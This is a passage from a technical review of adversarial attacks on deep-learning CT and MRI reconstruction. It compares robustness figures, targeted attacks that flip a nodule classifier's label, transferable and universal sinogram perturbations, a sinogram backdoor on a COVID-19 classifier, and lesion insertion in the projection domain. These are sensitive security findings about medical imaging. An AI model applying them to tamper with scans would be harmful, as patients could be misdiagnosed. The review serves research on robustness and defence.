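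A short conference paper by Zhang, Li and Chen (2021), in *Deep learning in image reconstruction*, deals more directly with false lesions. Barely noticeable noise caused well-known learned CT methods to produce "artifactual false-positive structures". The researchers describe adding the noise to the input image, so their result, like the attack by Huang and colleagues, does not show that a small change to the sinogram would have the same effect.

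### Attacks on total variation as well

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked the measurements directly and treated TV reconstruction in the same way as the networks. For each method N, they looked for the change e that makes

‖N(Au + e) − u‖₂

as large as possible while ‖e‖₂ stays below a fixed percentage of ‖Au‖₂. To attack TV, they had to calculate derivatives through the many repeated steps that TV takes to reach an image. They also chose the TV weight afresh for each noise level, which should have helped TV.

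Their CT test used simulated ellipses on a grid of 256 × 256 pixels. Sixty views gave 21,780 measurements for 65,536 unknown pixel values. The U-Net's image still looked almost perfect with a 1 per cent attack, but contained ellipses that did not belong there when the attack was increased to 2 per cent.

Genzel and colleagues then applied plain FBP to the altered data, and the false ellipses were already visible. FBP is linear and untrained, so it could not have learned to produce ellipses. The search had added something close to the projections of false ellipses to the data, although it was set up only to maximise error. In the MRI version of the experiment, TV produced the same false ellipses from data altered to cause errors in a network. Because changes of this kind put the false ellipses in the data itself, a better reconstruction algorithm does not protect against them.

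The CT evidence is limited, however. Calculating derivatives through the CT forward operator was so slow that the researchers show only individual images, not averages, for TV and one U-Net design. Also, even if an ellipse already appears in the FBP image, the U-Net may have made it stronger.

Their averages come from MRI, and the pattern there is clear. For 50 ellipse images at a noise level of 8 per cent, the mean errors, as a percentage of the true image's norm, were:

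| Method | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| U-Net | 3.7 | 20.4 |
| Unrolled network | 2.5 | 19.0 |

The networks performed better with random noise, but all three methods did about equally badly under attack. On 30 real knee scans, a 2.5 per cent attack raised TV's error from 8.4 to 13.0 per cent and the U-Net's only from 8.2 to 9.8 per cent. Genzel and colleagues concluded that networks can be about as robust as TV, or more so, without any special defence.

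They had, however, added random Gaussian noise of varying strength to the measurements during training, a technique called jittering. A U-Net trained on CT data without this noise did visibly worse under a 1 per cent attack and amplified distortions that were almost invisible in the FBP image. This is true instability, because the network created most of what appeared in the image. An unrolled network for a simpler problem, recovering handwritten digits, broke down suddenly at about 15 per cent when trained without noise. With jittering, an attack on the same CT design had to put recognisable ellipses into the data instead of relying on the network to magnify faint patterns.

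### One hundred chest slices

The largest of these CT experiments is the untargeted part of the work by Gandikota and colleagues, presented at a medical imaging conference in 2023. They attacked six methods on 100 chest slices from LoDoPaB-CT, with 20 search rounds and five random starts for each slice. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels, with budgets as a percentage of the sinogram's range of values:

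| Method | No attack | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | Largest amplification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 30.37 | 25.18 | 18.68 | 13.02 | 15.0 |
| TV | 31.62 | 25.20 | 18.32 | 12.99 | 16.5 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.55 | 21.14 | 13.90 | 8.64 | 30.5 |
| iRadonMap | 33.94 | 17.98 | 10.85 | 6.24 | 43.8 |
| FBP plus U-Net | 35.47 | 18.39 | 12.18 | 7.38 | 46.7 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.73 | 9.47 | 3.38 | 0.36 | 143.4 |

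Every network beat both classical methods when there was no attack, but did worse than both at an attack budget of 1 per cent. At that budget, the typical error in a pixel was about 5.5 per cent of the image's range for TV, 12 per cent for the U-Net and a third for learned primal-dual. A radiologist would presumably reject an image as bad as the one from learned primal-dual.

The final column is the largest value of

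‖N(f + δ) − N(f)‖ / ‖δ‖

in 1,500 attacks on each method. The largest value that any change at all could produce is the method's Lipschitz constant, the multiplier L in the stability theorem of the previous section. An attack can only show that the constant is at least a certain size, because a better search might find a worse change. By this measure, learned primal-dual was almost nine times as sensitive as TV. It was also the most accurate method on clean data, in line with the theoretical trade-off between accuracy and stability. But the trade-off isn't strict in practice: learned gradient descent was both more accurate and more stable than iRadonMap.

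A budget of 1 per cent of the range is smaller than the noise already in the data. The projections of a good reconstruction differ from the measured sinogram by about 1.5 per cent of the range, and nearly all of that is noise, which the networks handle well. The attack did far more damage than the noise because of its pattern. But the budget is large compared with a lesion. With 4,096 photons per detector cell, line integrals above about 8 leave less than one photon to count, so the range is about 8 and 1 per cent of it is roughly 0.08. The 10 mm lesion from the earlier sections adds only 0.010 to a ray, so an attacker with this budget could add the lesion's full projection to the data eight times over, without relying on any instability.

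#### Images that are wrong but fit the data

Learned primal-dual did worst under attack, even though it repeatedly compares its image with the data. At the 5 per cent budget, the typical error in its images was nearly as large as their entire range, yet their projections differed from the altered data by only about 4 per cent. The errors must consist mostly of patterns that barely affect the projections, so comparing the image with the data can't correct them.

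Gandikota and colleagues say that the attacks hardly affected data consistency. That is fair for some methods but understates the effect on learned primal-dual. At the 1 per cent budget, the U-Net's projections fitted the altered data at 35.7 decibels, compared with 36.5 before the attack, a drop that a hospital could easily overlook. For learned primal-dual, the figure fell from 36.5 to 25.5 decibels, so the mismatch became about three and a half times as large. This attack was the most damaging, but the larger mismatch also made it one of the easier ones to notice in the data.

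When the researchers repeated the experiment with 200 views, the networks were again less stable than the classical methods, but their ranking changed. iRadonMap became the most sensitive, with an amplification of 125, while the amplification for learned primal-dual fell to 108. For TV, it doubled to 34. So the ranking of networks on one scanner geometry may not hold on another.

#### One change for every patient

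The attacks described so far require the attacker to have the patient's sinogram and compute a change specific to it. Gandikota and colleagues also looked for a universal perturbation, a single δ that damages the images of many patients. They optimised it on 100 slices and tested it on 100 others. With a 1 per cent perturbation, average PSNR on the new slices fell from 31.87 to 23.27 for TV, from 35.67 to 18.59 for the U-Net and from 35.92 to 7.93 for learned primal-dual.

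This was expected for FBP, which is linear, so a given δ adds the same pattern to every patient's image. The networks are not linear, but they evidently behave similarly enough for one δ to work on nearly every patient. An attacker could prepare such a change before the patient arrives.

The universal results also indicate that the main experiment's 20 rounds were almost certainly too few to find the worst case. A change tailored to one slice should be at least as harmful as a shared one, yet on the same 100 slices the universal change did more damage than the changes computed for each slice separately, for every method and at every budget. The individual attacks underestimated the worst case by more for TV than for the U-Net. At 1 per cent, TV was 6.8 decibels ahead of the U-Net under the individual attacks and 4.9 ahead under the universal attack. The networks still do worse than TV, but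 by less than the main table suggests.

#### Changes that work on another algorithm

An attacker may not know which algorithm a hospital uses. To see how much that matters, the researchers computed changes for one method and fed the altered data to the others. These are some of the results at a budget of 2.5 per cent, again as average PSNR:

| Change computed for | FBP | TV | FBP plus U-Net | Learned primal-dual |
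|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.37 | 31.62 | 35.47 | 35.73 |
| FBP | 18.68 | 18.32 | 16.19 | 16.19 |
| TV | 19.19 | 18.32 | 16.94 | 16.75 |
| FBP plus U-Net | 22.03 | 21.38 | 12.19 | 14.10 |
| Learned primal-dual | 26.39 | 26.52 | 25.33 | 3.38 |

The first attack row matters most for security. FBP is a published formula, and a change computed only for FBP caused most of the damage to the U-Net that a change designed for the U-Net caused. An attacker can therefore spoil images from a secret commercial network without knowing its parameters, at least if that network behaves like the ones in this experiment. Changes computed for learned primal-dual caused severe damage in that network but fairly mild damage in the others, so they seem to exploit a peculiarity specific to it.

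### Why the studies disagree

Genzel and colleagues found that networks were about as robust as TV, while Gandikota and colleagues found them clearly less robust. The CT experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | CT test images | What the attack changed | Limit on the change | Noise in training | Attacked a classical method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One patient, 120 degrees | Input image of the U-Net | Penalty | None, then Poisson | No |
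| Antun and colleagues | Slices, 50 views | Image before projection | Penalty | Apparently none | No |
| Genzel and colleagues | Ellipses, 60 views | Sinogram | L2 norm | Gaussian, varying strength | Yes |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 100 chest slices | Sinogram | L-infinity norm | Poisson | Yes |

Experiments have tested this explanation, and it accounts for much of the contrast that Antun and colleagues reported. TV looks far more robust when it receives a change designed for another method. In the transfer table above, TV scores 26.52 decibels on data altered to attack learned primal-dual, but 18.32 on data altered to attack TV itself. Comparing 26.52 with learned primal-dual's 3.38 would exaggerate the difference between the two methods. But this explanation cannot account for why Genzel and Gandikota disagree, because both attacked TV directly.

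The studies use one norm to limit the size of the change and one to measure the damage. The norm that limits the change is unlikely to explain why Genzel's networks looked better. An attacker with an L2 budget can concentrate the change on a few rays, which an L-infinity budget prevents, so for the same overall size the L2 attack is at least as strong. If this choice of norm mattered, it should have made Genzel's networks look worse. However, none of the four studies ran the same CT attack under both L2 and L-infinity budgets.

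Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, tested the second choice using the ellipse images and two of the networks from Genzel's MRI experiments. They kept the L2 budget but targeted small discs across the image and judged the result by its largest single-pixel error. TV now did worse than the networks. Its images had bright spikes that were, on average, about 9, 6 and 3 times as tall as those in the perturbation when the scanner recorded 11, 17 and 32 per cent of the full data, respectively. These factors are close to the ratio of full to recorded data. The networks magnified the changes much less once the budget exceeded 1 per cent.

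The choice of measure can therefore reverse the ranking, and the largest local error is arguably more relevant to a false lesion than the average error over the slice. The spikes are only a few pixels wide and look nothing like disease, and Alaifari and colleagues call them toy artefacts. The choice of measure also does not explain why Genzel and Gandikota disagree, since both scored average error.

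**Noise in training** is probably the most important difference, and researchers have partly tested it. Genzel's comparison of a U-Net trained with and without jittering (adding random noise to the training inputs) supports this, though the CT evidence consists only of individual images. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) studied the question systematically with U-Nets for photographs and MRI. Jittering made the networks much more robust. For denoising, it worked as well as training on attacks. For deblurring and for reconstruction from incomplete data, which is closer to CT, it helped but was sometimes less effective than training on attacks.

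Krainovic and colleagues also calculate the price in a simple case, a signal known to lie in a certain subspace. If the signal has energy c, the noise within that subspace has energy s, and the method is designed for attacks of energy ε², the best linear method of this kind has an average squared error without any attack of

c·s / (c + s − ε²)

With c = 1 and s = 0.1, designing for attacks of energy 0.5 raises this error from 0.09 to 0.17. Making a network more robust can therefore cause it to lose real detail.

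Training with noise is not enough to make a network stable. Gandikota's networks were trained on data with realistic Poisson noise and were still unstable. Huang and colleagues retrained their network with Poisson noise, but this did not protect it from attack. Antun and colleagues list AUTOMAP, one of the MRI networks they found unstable, as trained with white noise. Stability may depend on the strength and variety of the noise. Genzel's networks were trained on many noise levels, while Gandikota's were trained only on the noise of one simulated dose. Retraining Gandikota's networks with stronger, varied noise and attacking them again would test this, but none of these studies did so.

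**The type of image.** Ellipses are much simpler than a chest, and a network can learn nearly everything about them. Genzel's knee scans are evidence against this explanation, because the networks did even better relative to TV on real anatomy. But those were MRI scans, and the MRI measurements in these experiments preserve the size of every component they record, whereas the CT forward operator has many small singular values even where data were recorded. None of these studies attacked the same CT networks on both ellipses and patient images.

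The pattern of measurement also matters, as Genzel and colleagues found in tests on MRI. When they switched from radial lines to the vertical lines used in a public competition, both TV and a network became more fragile and produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the new pattern recorded more data.

The network's design is another possible cause. Genzel's unrolled network was the most robust design in the MRI experiments, but learned primal-dual, which is also an unrolled network, was the least robust in Gandikota's main experiment. Genzel and colleagues did not attack an unrolled network on CT, and they say they do not claim that every learned method is stable.

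The two groups also got different results on transfer. Changes computed for TV did not disrupt the networks in Genzel's MRI experiments, but they strongly disrupted those tested on Gandikota's chest CT slices. This fits the idea that CT and MRI behave differently, but the training noise also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Buğday and colleagues wrote that the literature seems to favour the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but that researchers have reached no consensus. The results of their own MRI attacks contradict Genzel's finding that networks are resilient.

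Recent robustness tests for CT have mostly used random noise or inserted patterns, which are easier to run than a search for the worst case. *LAMA-Net* (2025) repeats the inserted-text test of Antun and colleagues on a network that works on both the sinogram and the image. Trained only on clean data, the network reproduced the added text without spreading errors elsewhere. This is a better result than Ell-50's, but an attacker would search for a harmful change rather than use random noise or inserted text.

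*Adaptive Weighted Total Variation boosted by learning techniques in few-view tomographic imaging* (2025) tests networks at three times the noise level they were trained on. The networks' images lost structural detail, and a total variation step afterwards restored much of the contrast and sharpness. As in the jittering experiments, a network is least reliable on noise it was not trained on.

*Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) compares only classical methods. With 60 views, FBP amplified errors by a factor of about 31 on average, while TV stayed close to the true image. The test image was the Shepp–Logan phantom, a standard drawing of a head made of evenly shaded ellipses. It fits TV's assumptions almost perfectly, so TV probably did better than it would on a real chest. Random noise is also a poor test of the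 worst case. In Genzel's MRI experiments, an attack caused roughly four to eight times as much error as random noise of the same size.

Attacks on diffusion models are even rarer. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) computes worst-case changes for one network and tests whether they also affect diffusion models, but only for MRI. Gandikota and colleagues left generative methods out of their CT experiments because attacking them would have taken too much computation.

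## Experiments that aim at one lesion

An attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis needs an image that looks normal except in one place. Untargeted attacks don't produce one because they weight damage to the spine and damage to a nodule equally. A targeted attack needs a formula for what should appear at the chosen place, and a formula for "a nodule that looks malignant" is hard to write. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used a nodule classifier to guide the search, and tested the method on 100 chest slices from LoDoPaB-CT.

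### The search, term by term

Their localized attack makes

E( C( crop( N(f + δ) ) ), y )

as large as possible while ‖δ‖∞ stays within the budget ε. The crop keeps only a small patch of the attacked reconstruction, N(f + δ), around a nodule whose position radiologists had already marked. The classifier C turns the patch into a probability that the nodule is malignant, and y is the label C gave to the same patch before the attack.

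E is the binary cross-entropy, which here equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that C assigns to the old label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 2.3 at 10 per cent, so a search that raises E pushes C towards the other label. Because y comes from the unattacked image and not from a diagnosis, an attack succeeds if the label changes, whether or not the first label was right.

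This formula doesn't limit changes to the rest of the image, so the researchers added a mask. They drew a soft-edged spot over the nodule, computed the spot's projections and scaled them so that the largest value was 1. At every step of the search, they multiplied δ by this mask. This kept the full change for rays through the middle of the nodule, part of it for rays near the edge, and none for rays that missed the nodule. In the sinogram, the remaining changes form a band along the sine curve that the nodule traces as the scanner turns.

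Each of those rays also crosses healthy tissue in front of and behind the nodule. The damage stays mostly local because rays from all directions meet at the nodule, where their changes can add up, while elsewhere the changes are spread thinly.

The search ran for at most 50 rounds from each of five random starts, and stopped as soon as the label changed.

### Changing the label without changing the picture

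What such an attack can prove depends on the classifier. Genzel and colleagues had demonstrated the problem using images of handwritten digits. They reconstructed each 784-pixel image from only 300 random measurements, using either TV or a network. They then trained a separate, ordinary network to identify the digit in the reconstructed image, and searched for the change in the measurements that most favoured a wrong digit over the right one.

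On 50 digits, the classifier was almost always right when the changes were small, and always wrong once they passed a certain size. In the published example, every reconstruction is still recognisable as a 9, including those the classifier labelled as another digit. This happened with both TV and the networks. The reconstruction methods had turned a small change in the data into a small change in the image, as they should, but the classifier was too sensitive to that change.

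Gandikota and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier so that the attack would have to change the nodule's appearance to change its label. The classifier's developers had repeatedly altered nodule images to cause errors and trained the network to give the correct label anyway. This training makes changes too faint to see less likely to alter the label.

The developers trained the classifier against a single-step attack, and networks trained this way often remain vulnerable to longer searches like the one used here. The classifier's weaknesses may therefore still have contributed to some of the label changes.

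In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues altered CT sinograms so that the images looked the same but diagnostic software misread them. They used a backdoor, a hidden rule that a network learns from manipulated training examples and follows only when a certain pattern is present. The network classified scans as COVID-19 or normal, and the pattern was a fixed array added to the sinogram.

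FBP images from the altered sinograms matched the originals at 42 decibels, with no noticeable difference. The network still gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98 per cent of them, while it classified 99 per cent of unaltered scans correctly. With the pattern at a tenth of its strength, the attack worked on fewer than 3 per cent. An older kind of pattern, a small white square, worked just as often when added to the sinogram, but it spoiled the image, which matched the original at only 16 decibels.

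Yang and colleagues' claim that an attacker needs only access to the scanner holds on the day of the attack, but the network must already have learned from altered scans. The attack does not visibly change the image, so a radiologist would see nothing wrong. The backdoor is dangerous only where a hospital acts on the software's answer. A phantom lesion, by contrast, can mislead both the radiologist and the software.

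### One hundred nodules

In the experiment of Gandikota and colleagues, the predicted malignancy changed in all 100 slices for all six reconstruction methods, even at the smallest budget, 1 per cent of the sinogram's range. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels at that budget, compared with the true image, inside and outside the patch:

| Method | Inside, before | Inside, after | Outside, before | Outside, after |
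|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 31.45 | 22.29 | 30.86 | 30.83 |
| TV | 31.84 | 22.70 | 32.37 | 32.32 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.86 | 22.02 | 35.82 | 35.71 |
| iRadonMap | 34.07 | 18.85 | 35.27 | 35.12 |
| FBP plus U-Net | 35.67 | 19.43 | 36.95 | 36.61 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.97 | 18.34 | 37.23 | 35.08 |

For FBP plus U-Net, the typical error inside the patch rose from 1.6 to 11 per cent of the image's range. In a slice whose values span 2,000 HU, that is from about 33 to about 210 HU, which is easily visible. The published examples also show visible changes to the nodules, so the effect was not limited to the classifier's output.

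The error outside the patch hardly changed. Because the patch covers only about 1 per cent of the slice, the PSNR of the whole U-Net image fell by just two decibels, from 36.94 to 34.85. That is still higher than FBP (30.86) and TV (32.36) achieved on these slices with unaltered data. A hospital that judged reconstructions by average quality would therefore rate the attacked U-Net image above an FBP image made from unaltered data.

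Agreement with the measured data also gave little sign of the attack, because the false nodule fitted the patient's original data almost as well as the true nodule did. Before the attack, the U-Net's projections agreed with the sinogram at 36.50 decibels. After it, they agreed with the altered sinogram at 36.43 decibels and with the original at 36.46.

#### How small the changes were

The clean and altered sinograms agreed to about 55 decibels, compared with about 40 in the untargeted attacks at the same nominal budget. Agreement was closer because the mask removed the change from most rays. The typical change over the whole sinogram was 0.18 per cent of the range, about an eighth of the noise.

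Gandikota and colleagues call this change extremely small, which is true relative to the whole sinogram but not relative to the projection of a nodule. The change has an L2 norm of about 10. The projection of the example disc in earlier sections had a norm of 0.82 because the disc was only 50 HU denser than soft tissue. A solid lung nodule of the same width is roughly 850 HU denser than the air-filled tissue around it, so its projection has a norm of about 14. The attack therefore changed the data by about 70 per cent as much as adding a 10 mm nodule would.

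With a change of that size, an attacker doesn't need an unstable algorithm, because any method that can show nodules must respond to data changes on this scale. It is therefore unsurprising that the attack also worked on FBP and TV. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the CT equations, which probably contributes, but the size of the change may be enough to explain it.

At the 5 per cent budget, the altered images from all six methods agreed better with the original sinogram than with the altered one, so much of each change must have consisted of patterns that the final image did not reproduce. A more careful attacker could perhaps have produced the same effect with a smaller change.

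#### Networks and classical methods under the same attack

The gap between networks and classical methods is much narrower in the targeted attacks than in the untargeted ones. In the untargeted attacks, the typical error of learned primal-dual at the 1 per cent budget was about six times that of TV. In the targeted attacks, its typical error inside the patch was 1.7 times that of TV (12 against 7 per cent of the range), and learned gradient descent did about as well as FBP.

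This comparison is rough because the search stopped once the label changed and did not look for the worst possible damage. With learned gradient descent, the images were hardly worse inside the patch at 5 per cent (21.11 decibels) than at 1 per cent (22.02). Since every attack succeeded at the smallest budget, the experiment can't show which method is hardest to attack or how small a budget would have been enough.

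Learned primal-dual was again the exception, in that the attack was no longer local at the 5 per cent budget. Its PSNR outside the patch fell from 37.23 to 25.72 decibels. An attacker who wanted to preserve the rest of the image would have needed a smaller change.

According to Gandikota and colleagues, however, preliminary tests by Genzel's group indicated that reconstruction networks largely resist targeted changes. The two groups used different networks, images and targets, and no one has run both kinds of attack on the same CT networks.

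#### What the classifier could judge

All 100 slices already contained a nodule. The attack made the nodule look more or less suspicious, which could alter a patient's treatment, but it did not place a lesion in healthy tissue. The experiment does not show whether adding a nodule to clear lung would be harder, because the whole structure has to appear, or easier, because a small, faint nodule might be enough to cause alarm. The results also combine attacks that made benign nodules look malignant with attacks that did the reverse, so they do not show whether one type damages the image more.

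No radiologist looked at the images. The classifier was trained on ratings from four radiologists, who graded each nodule by its appearance, from probably benign to probably malignant. Its output therefore estimates how suspicious a nodule would look to them, which is close to what an attacker wants to control. But it was trained on ordinary CT images, so its estimate may be useless for an image that no scanner would normally produce.

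### Several nodules that fit the same data

The classifier came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, which also shows how much the classifier's output can differ from human judgement. In *Explorable Data Consistent CT Reconstruction*, Dröge, Bahat and colleagues (2022) left the sinogram unchanged and examined how different a nodule could look while still fitting it. They stress that this is not an adversarial attack. They wanted to show doctors the most and least worrying images that the measurements allow, instead of one image chosen arbitrarily from that range.

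They searched for an image x that makes the sum of three terms small:

mismatch(Ax, f) + λ₁ · (distance of the predicted malignancy from a chosen level) + λ₂ · TV(patch)

The mismatch is the average squared difference between the image's projections and the measured data. The second term pushes the nodule towards a malignancy level that the user picks between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged this term over rotated and rescaled copies of the patch to stop the search from exploiting a quirk of the classifier. The third term discourages speckle.

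For 100 slices, half of them with malignant nodules, they pushed each nodule as far as possible towards the opposite label. The results depend on the number of views. Mismatches are in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Views | Malignant nodules: final malignancy | Mismatch | Benign nodules: final malignancy | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003 | 2.1 | 0.960 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 3.4 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0.423 | 30.2 | 0.922 | 5.8 |
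| 360 | 0.526 | 62.2 | 0.802 | 13.5 |

With 50 or 100 views, the data hardly restricted the classifier's output in either direction. In one slice with 50 views, the nodule could almost disappear. These results show, on real nodules, the ambiguity that the theory of hallucinations describes.

More views restricted the search more for malignant nodules than for benign ones. With 360 views, the malignant nodules still scored 0.53 on average, and even this required a mismatch 30 times as large as with 50 views. The benign nodules reached 0.80 with a much smaller mismatch. It was therefore easier to make a benign nodule look malignant than the reverse. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that malignant nodules tend to be larger, so hiding one means removing more material, while ragged edges may be enough to make a benign nodule look suspicious.

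The images produced by Dröge and colleagues are a reason for caution about all these scores. In a slice with 50 views, the classifier rated the nodule in the FBP image at 0.2. When Dröge and colleagues aimed for a rating of 0.5 or more, black areas appeared around the nodule and the image looked unrealistic. Only shifts of about 0.1 from the original rating produced realistic images, and even these noticeably changed the nodule's appearance. A radiologist would therefore accept a much narrower range of images than the classifier did.

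The same doubt applies to the localized attack, which used the same trained classifier but neither the rotated copies nor the smoothing term. Some of the 100 labels it changed may be for nodules that a radiologist would dismiss as artefacts. The count is good evidence that small regions of a CT image are easy to alter through the projection data, but much weaker evidence that the result would be mistaken for cancer.

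Dröge and colleagues also compared the mismatch along rays that cross the nodule with the mismatch along the other rays. With 50 views, the altered nodule left no visible trace, but with 360 views its rays fitted noticeably worse than the others, so someone who knew where to look could see the alteration. The test requires an unaltered sinogram, so it offers little protection against someone who can change the data.

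### Adding a lesion where there was none

No published CT experiment appears to have attacked a reconstruction algorithm to place a new lesion in healthy tissue. But medical physicists have for years added lesions to CT images by altering the projection data, to test how well a scanner shows disease. They need many images in which they know exactly where the lesions are, and real cases take a long time to collect.

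Physicists at the Mayo Clinic described the method in *Lesion insertion in the projection domain* (2015). They cut a lesion out of a patient's image and calculated its projections for the geometry of one commercial scanner, including the spiral path of the source. The calculation also has to match the scanner's correction for beam hardening, the rise in a beam's average photon energy as it passes through the body. They then decoded the patient's raw data, added the lesion's projections, converted the result back into the manufacturer's format and had the scanner reconstruct the image.

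This is the first of the two routes to a false lesion. It adds a real lesion's signal and needs no flaw in the algorithm. To test realism, the team moved liver lesions to new positions that a radiologist had chosen in the same patients. Two experienced radiologists could not pick out the inserted lesions. An inserted lesion also changed in appearance with the scanner's reconstruction settings, as a real one would, whereas someone who paints a lesion onto a finished image has to imitate that effect by hand.

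Later work extended the method to other organs and scanners. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a projection-domain lung nodule insertion technique in thoracic computed tomography*, inserted 32 lung nodules taken from 21 patients. Four doctors scored the inserted and original nodules in random order and told them apart only slightly better than chance. Gong, Kharat and colleagues (2025), in *Insertion of hepatic lesions into clinical photon-counting-detector CT projection data*, used data from a newer type of scanner that counts single photons and sorts them by energy, so the lesion's projections had to be right at several energies. After reconstruction with the manufacturer's software, the inserted liver lesions differed from the originals by −1.8 HU on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 HU.

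These three studies are stronger evidence than the attack experiments on whether altered projection data can yield a convincing false lesion, because they used patients' raw data and commercial reconstruction, and people judged the results. None was designed to keep the change small or hide it from a check of the data, so they do not show whether an unstable algorithm would let an attacker succeed with a smaller change. The physicists also knew the scanner's geometry and data format in detail.

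### Drawing a chosen detail in MRI

The nearest experiment that combines a new structure with a strict budget is on MRI. In the attack outlined earlier, published in February 2026, Buğday and colleagues chose a short white line in the middle of a knee or brain image as the detail to insert. Written out, the sum that their search makes as small as possible is

‖m ⊙ (N(f + δ) − t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (N(f + δ) − N(f))‖² / |1 − m|

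Here t is the image with the line, and m is a mask that equals 1 on the marked area and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and |m| is the number of marked pixels. Dividing each term by its own number of pixels matters because the line covers so little of the image that the search could otherwise score well without reproducing it.

Unlike the attack on lung nodules, this one needs no classifier, because the attacker supplies the target picture directly. The target could be any shape. The researchers suggest pasting in a torn meniscus from another patient's knee, but have not yet done so.

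The attack could change each measured value by at most one millionth, in the units of the data. MRI measurements are complex numbers, and changing only their real parts was enough. The researchers attacked two networks that others had trained, a U-Net and the end-to-end variational network (VarNet), an unrolled design. They measured the effect by the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE), the size of the difference between two images as a fraction of the image itself. In the table, "Input" is the image that an inverse Fourier transform gives without any network. A coil is one of the scanner's receiving antennas.

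| Network | Scans | Input, NRMSE | Reconstruction, NRMSE | Reconstruction, PSNR | Reconstruction, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Knee, one coil | 0.01 | 0.17 | 34.2 | 0.95 |
| U-Net | Knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.23 | 28.5 | 0.82 |
| U-Net | Brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.76 | 26.0 | 0.68 |
| VarNet | Knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.42 | 31.7 | 0.93 |
| VarNet | Brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.10 | 41.7 | 0.98 |

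A change of 1 or 2 per cent in the input thus changed the reconstruction by 10 to 76 per cent. This is clear evidence of instability, since a stable method's output would have changed by roughly the same amount as its input. Neither network was consistently safer. VarNet did far better on brains, but on knees the attack changed VarNet's images more when measured by NRMSE and the U-Net's more when measured by PSNR and SSIM.

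The evidence that the line appeared is weaker than Buğday and colleagues suggest. They count the attack as successful because the sum above was almost always 10⁻⁸ or less. But a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ is an error of 0.0001 per pixel. If an error of that size amounts to 23 per cent of a knee image, as the table implies, typical pixel values are only about 0.0004, and a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ is not negligible. A separate score for the marked area would have settled whether the line appeared, but the paper does not give one.

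The large errors also show that the attack altered more than its target, because a thin line alone could hardly change an image by 76 per cent. The researchers report distortions far outside the marked area, some of which resembled extra folds in the brain or changed the shape of the knee joint. They consider these biologically plausible and potentially misleading to an expert, but no radiologist took part. Such side effects are a nuisance to an attacker who wants a particular diagnosis, but they may be worse for the patient than the line, because an altered joint is easier to mistake for real anatomy than a white line in the middle of a knee.

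The result may not carry over to CT, because every MRI measurement affects the whole image, while a CT ray depends only on the tissue along its path. Buğday and colleagues also found that the attack harmed scans with several coils more than scans with one, perhaps because the attacker can spread the change over more data. CT doesn't use coils, but a sinogram has a very large number of values.

#### Why the usual scores did not flag the change

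The scores in the table compare an attacked reconstruction with the clean one, but a hospital would not have the clean reconstruction. Buğday and colleagues therefore tested a check that needs only the measurements. They reconstructed one image with the network and another with TV from the same data, assuming the false detail would not appear in the TV image, and scored how well the two agreed. If the two images agreed noticeably less for attacked scans than for clean ones, a simple threshold on the score would detect the attacks.

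The PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM values of attacked and clean scans overlapped almost completely, so checking them would not reliably reveal an attack. The one partial exception was an unusual cluster of low SSIM values among the U-Net's brain images, which did not recur with the other network or with knee images. The researchers had not tried to evade this check, so an attacker who included it in the search would presumably be even harder to detect.

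This is probably because TV and a network produce different images from every scan. TV smooths fine texture that the network keeps, and this difference extends over the whole image, so one more local difference hardly changes the total difference.

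## How researchers decide what counts as a small change

To cause a wrong diagnosis, an attacker must make the altered projection data look like those of an ordinary scan to any software that checks them. The false lesion and the rest of the image must also convince a radiologist. A perturbation budget limits only the change to the data, and researchers have chosen their budgets in ways that are hard to compare.

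The idea of a budget comes from attacks on software that labels pictures, where a person and the software look at the same image. The change must alter the software's answer but not the person's. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* writes the condition on the person's answer as h(x) = h(x + δ), where h is that answer. In that work, the answer was a position and a score from 0 (no insert in the test object) to 3 (an insert is certainly there). An attack that draws a false lesion, however, succeeds only if the person's answer changes.

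An attack can pass a check of the projection data but fail a check of the image, or the reverse. When Gandikota and colleagues attacked learned primal-dual, changes smaller than the noise ruined the image, so the data might have passed but the image would not have. In the reverse case, the image shows a believable nodule but the data contain an odd pattern. This case is more dangerous wherever nobody inspects the raw data.

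### How studies set their budgets

Only one of the budgets compared here is supported by a physical measurement, and it comes from MRI. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) attacked two networks that reconstruct knee scans. They measured the scanner's thermal noise in the empty background of the images, found that their changes were of similar size, and concluded that noise like these changes could plausibly occur in practice. That conclusion is too strong, because they compared the size of the noise but not its pattern, and random noise almost never takes the pattern an attacker would compute.

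| Study | Scans | What the budget limits | How the researchers chose it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | CT | Largest change to any value | Share of the sinogram's range, with no reason given | 1, 2.5 and 5% |
| Genzel and colleagues | CT, MRI | L2 norm, relative to the clean data | Raised it until TV images became unacceptable | Up to 2% in the CT example |
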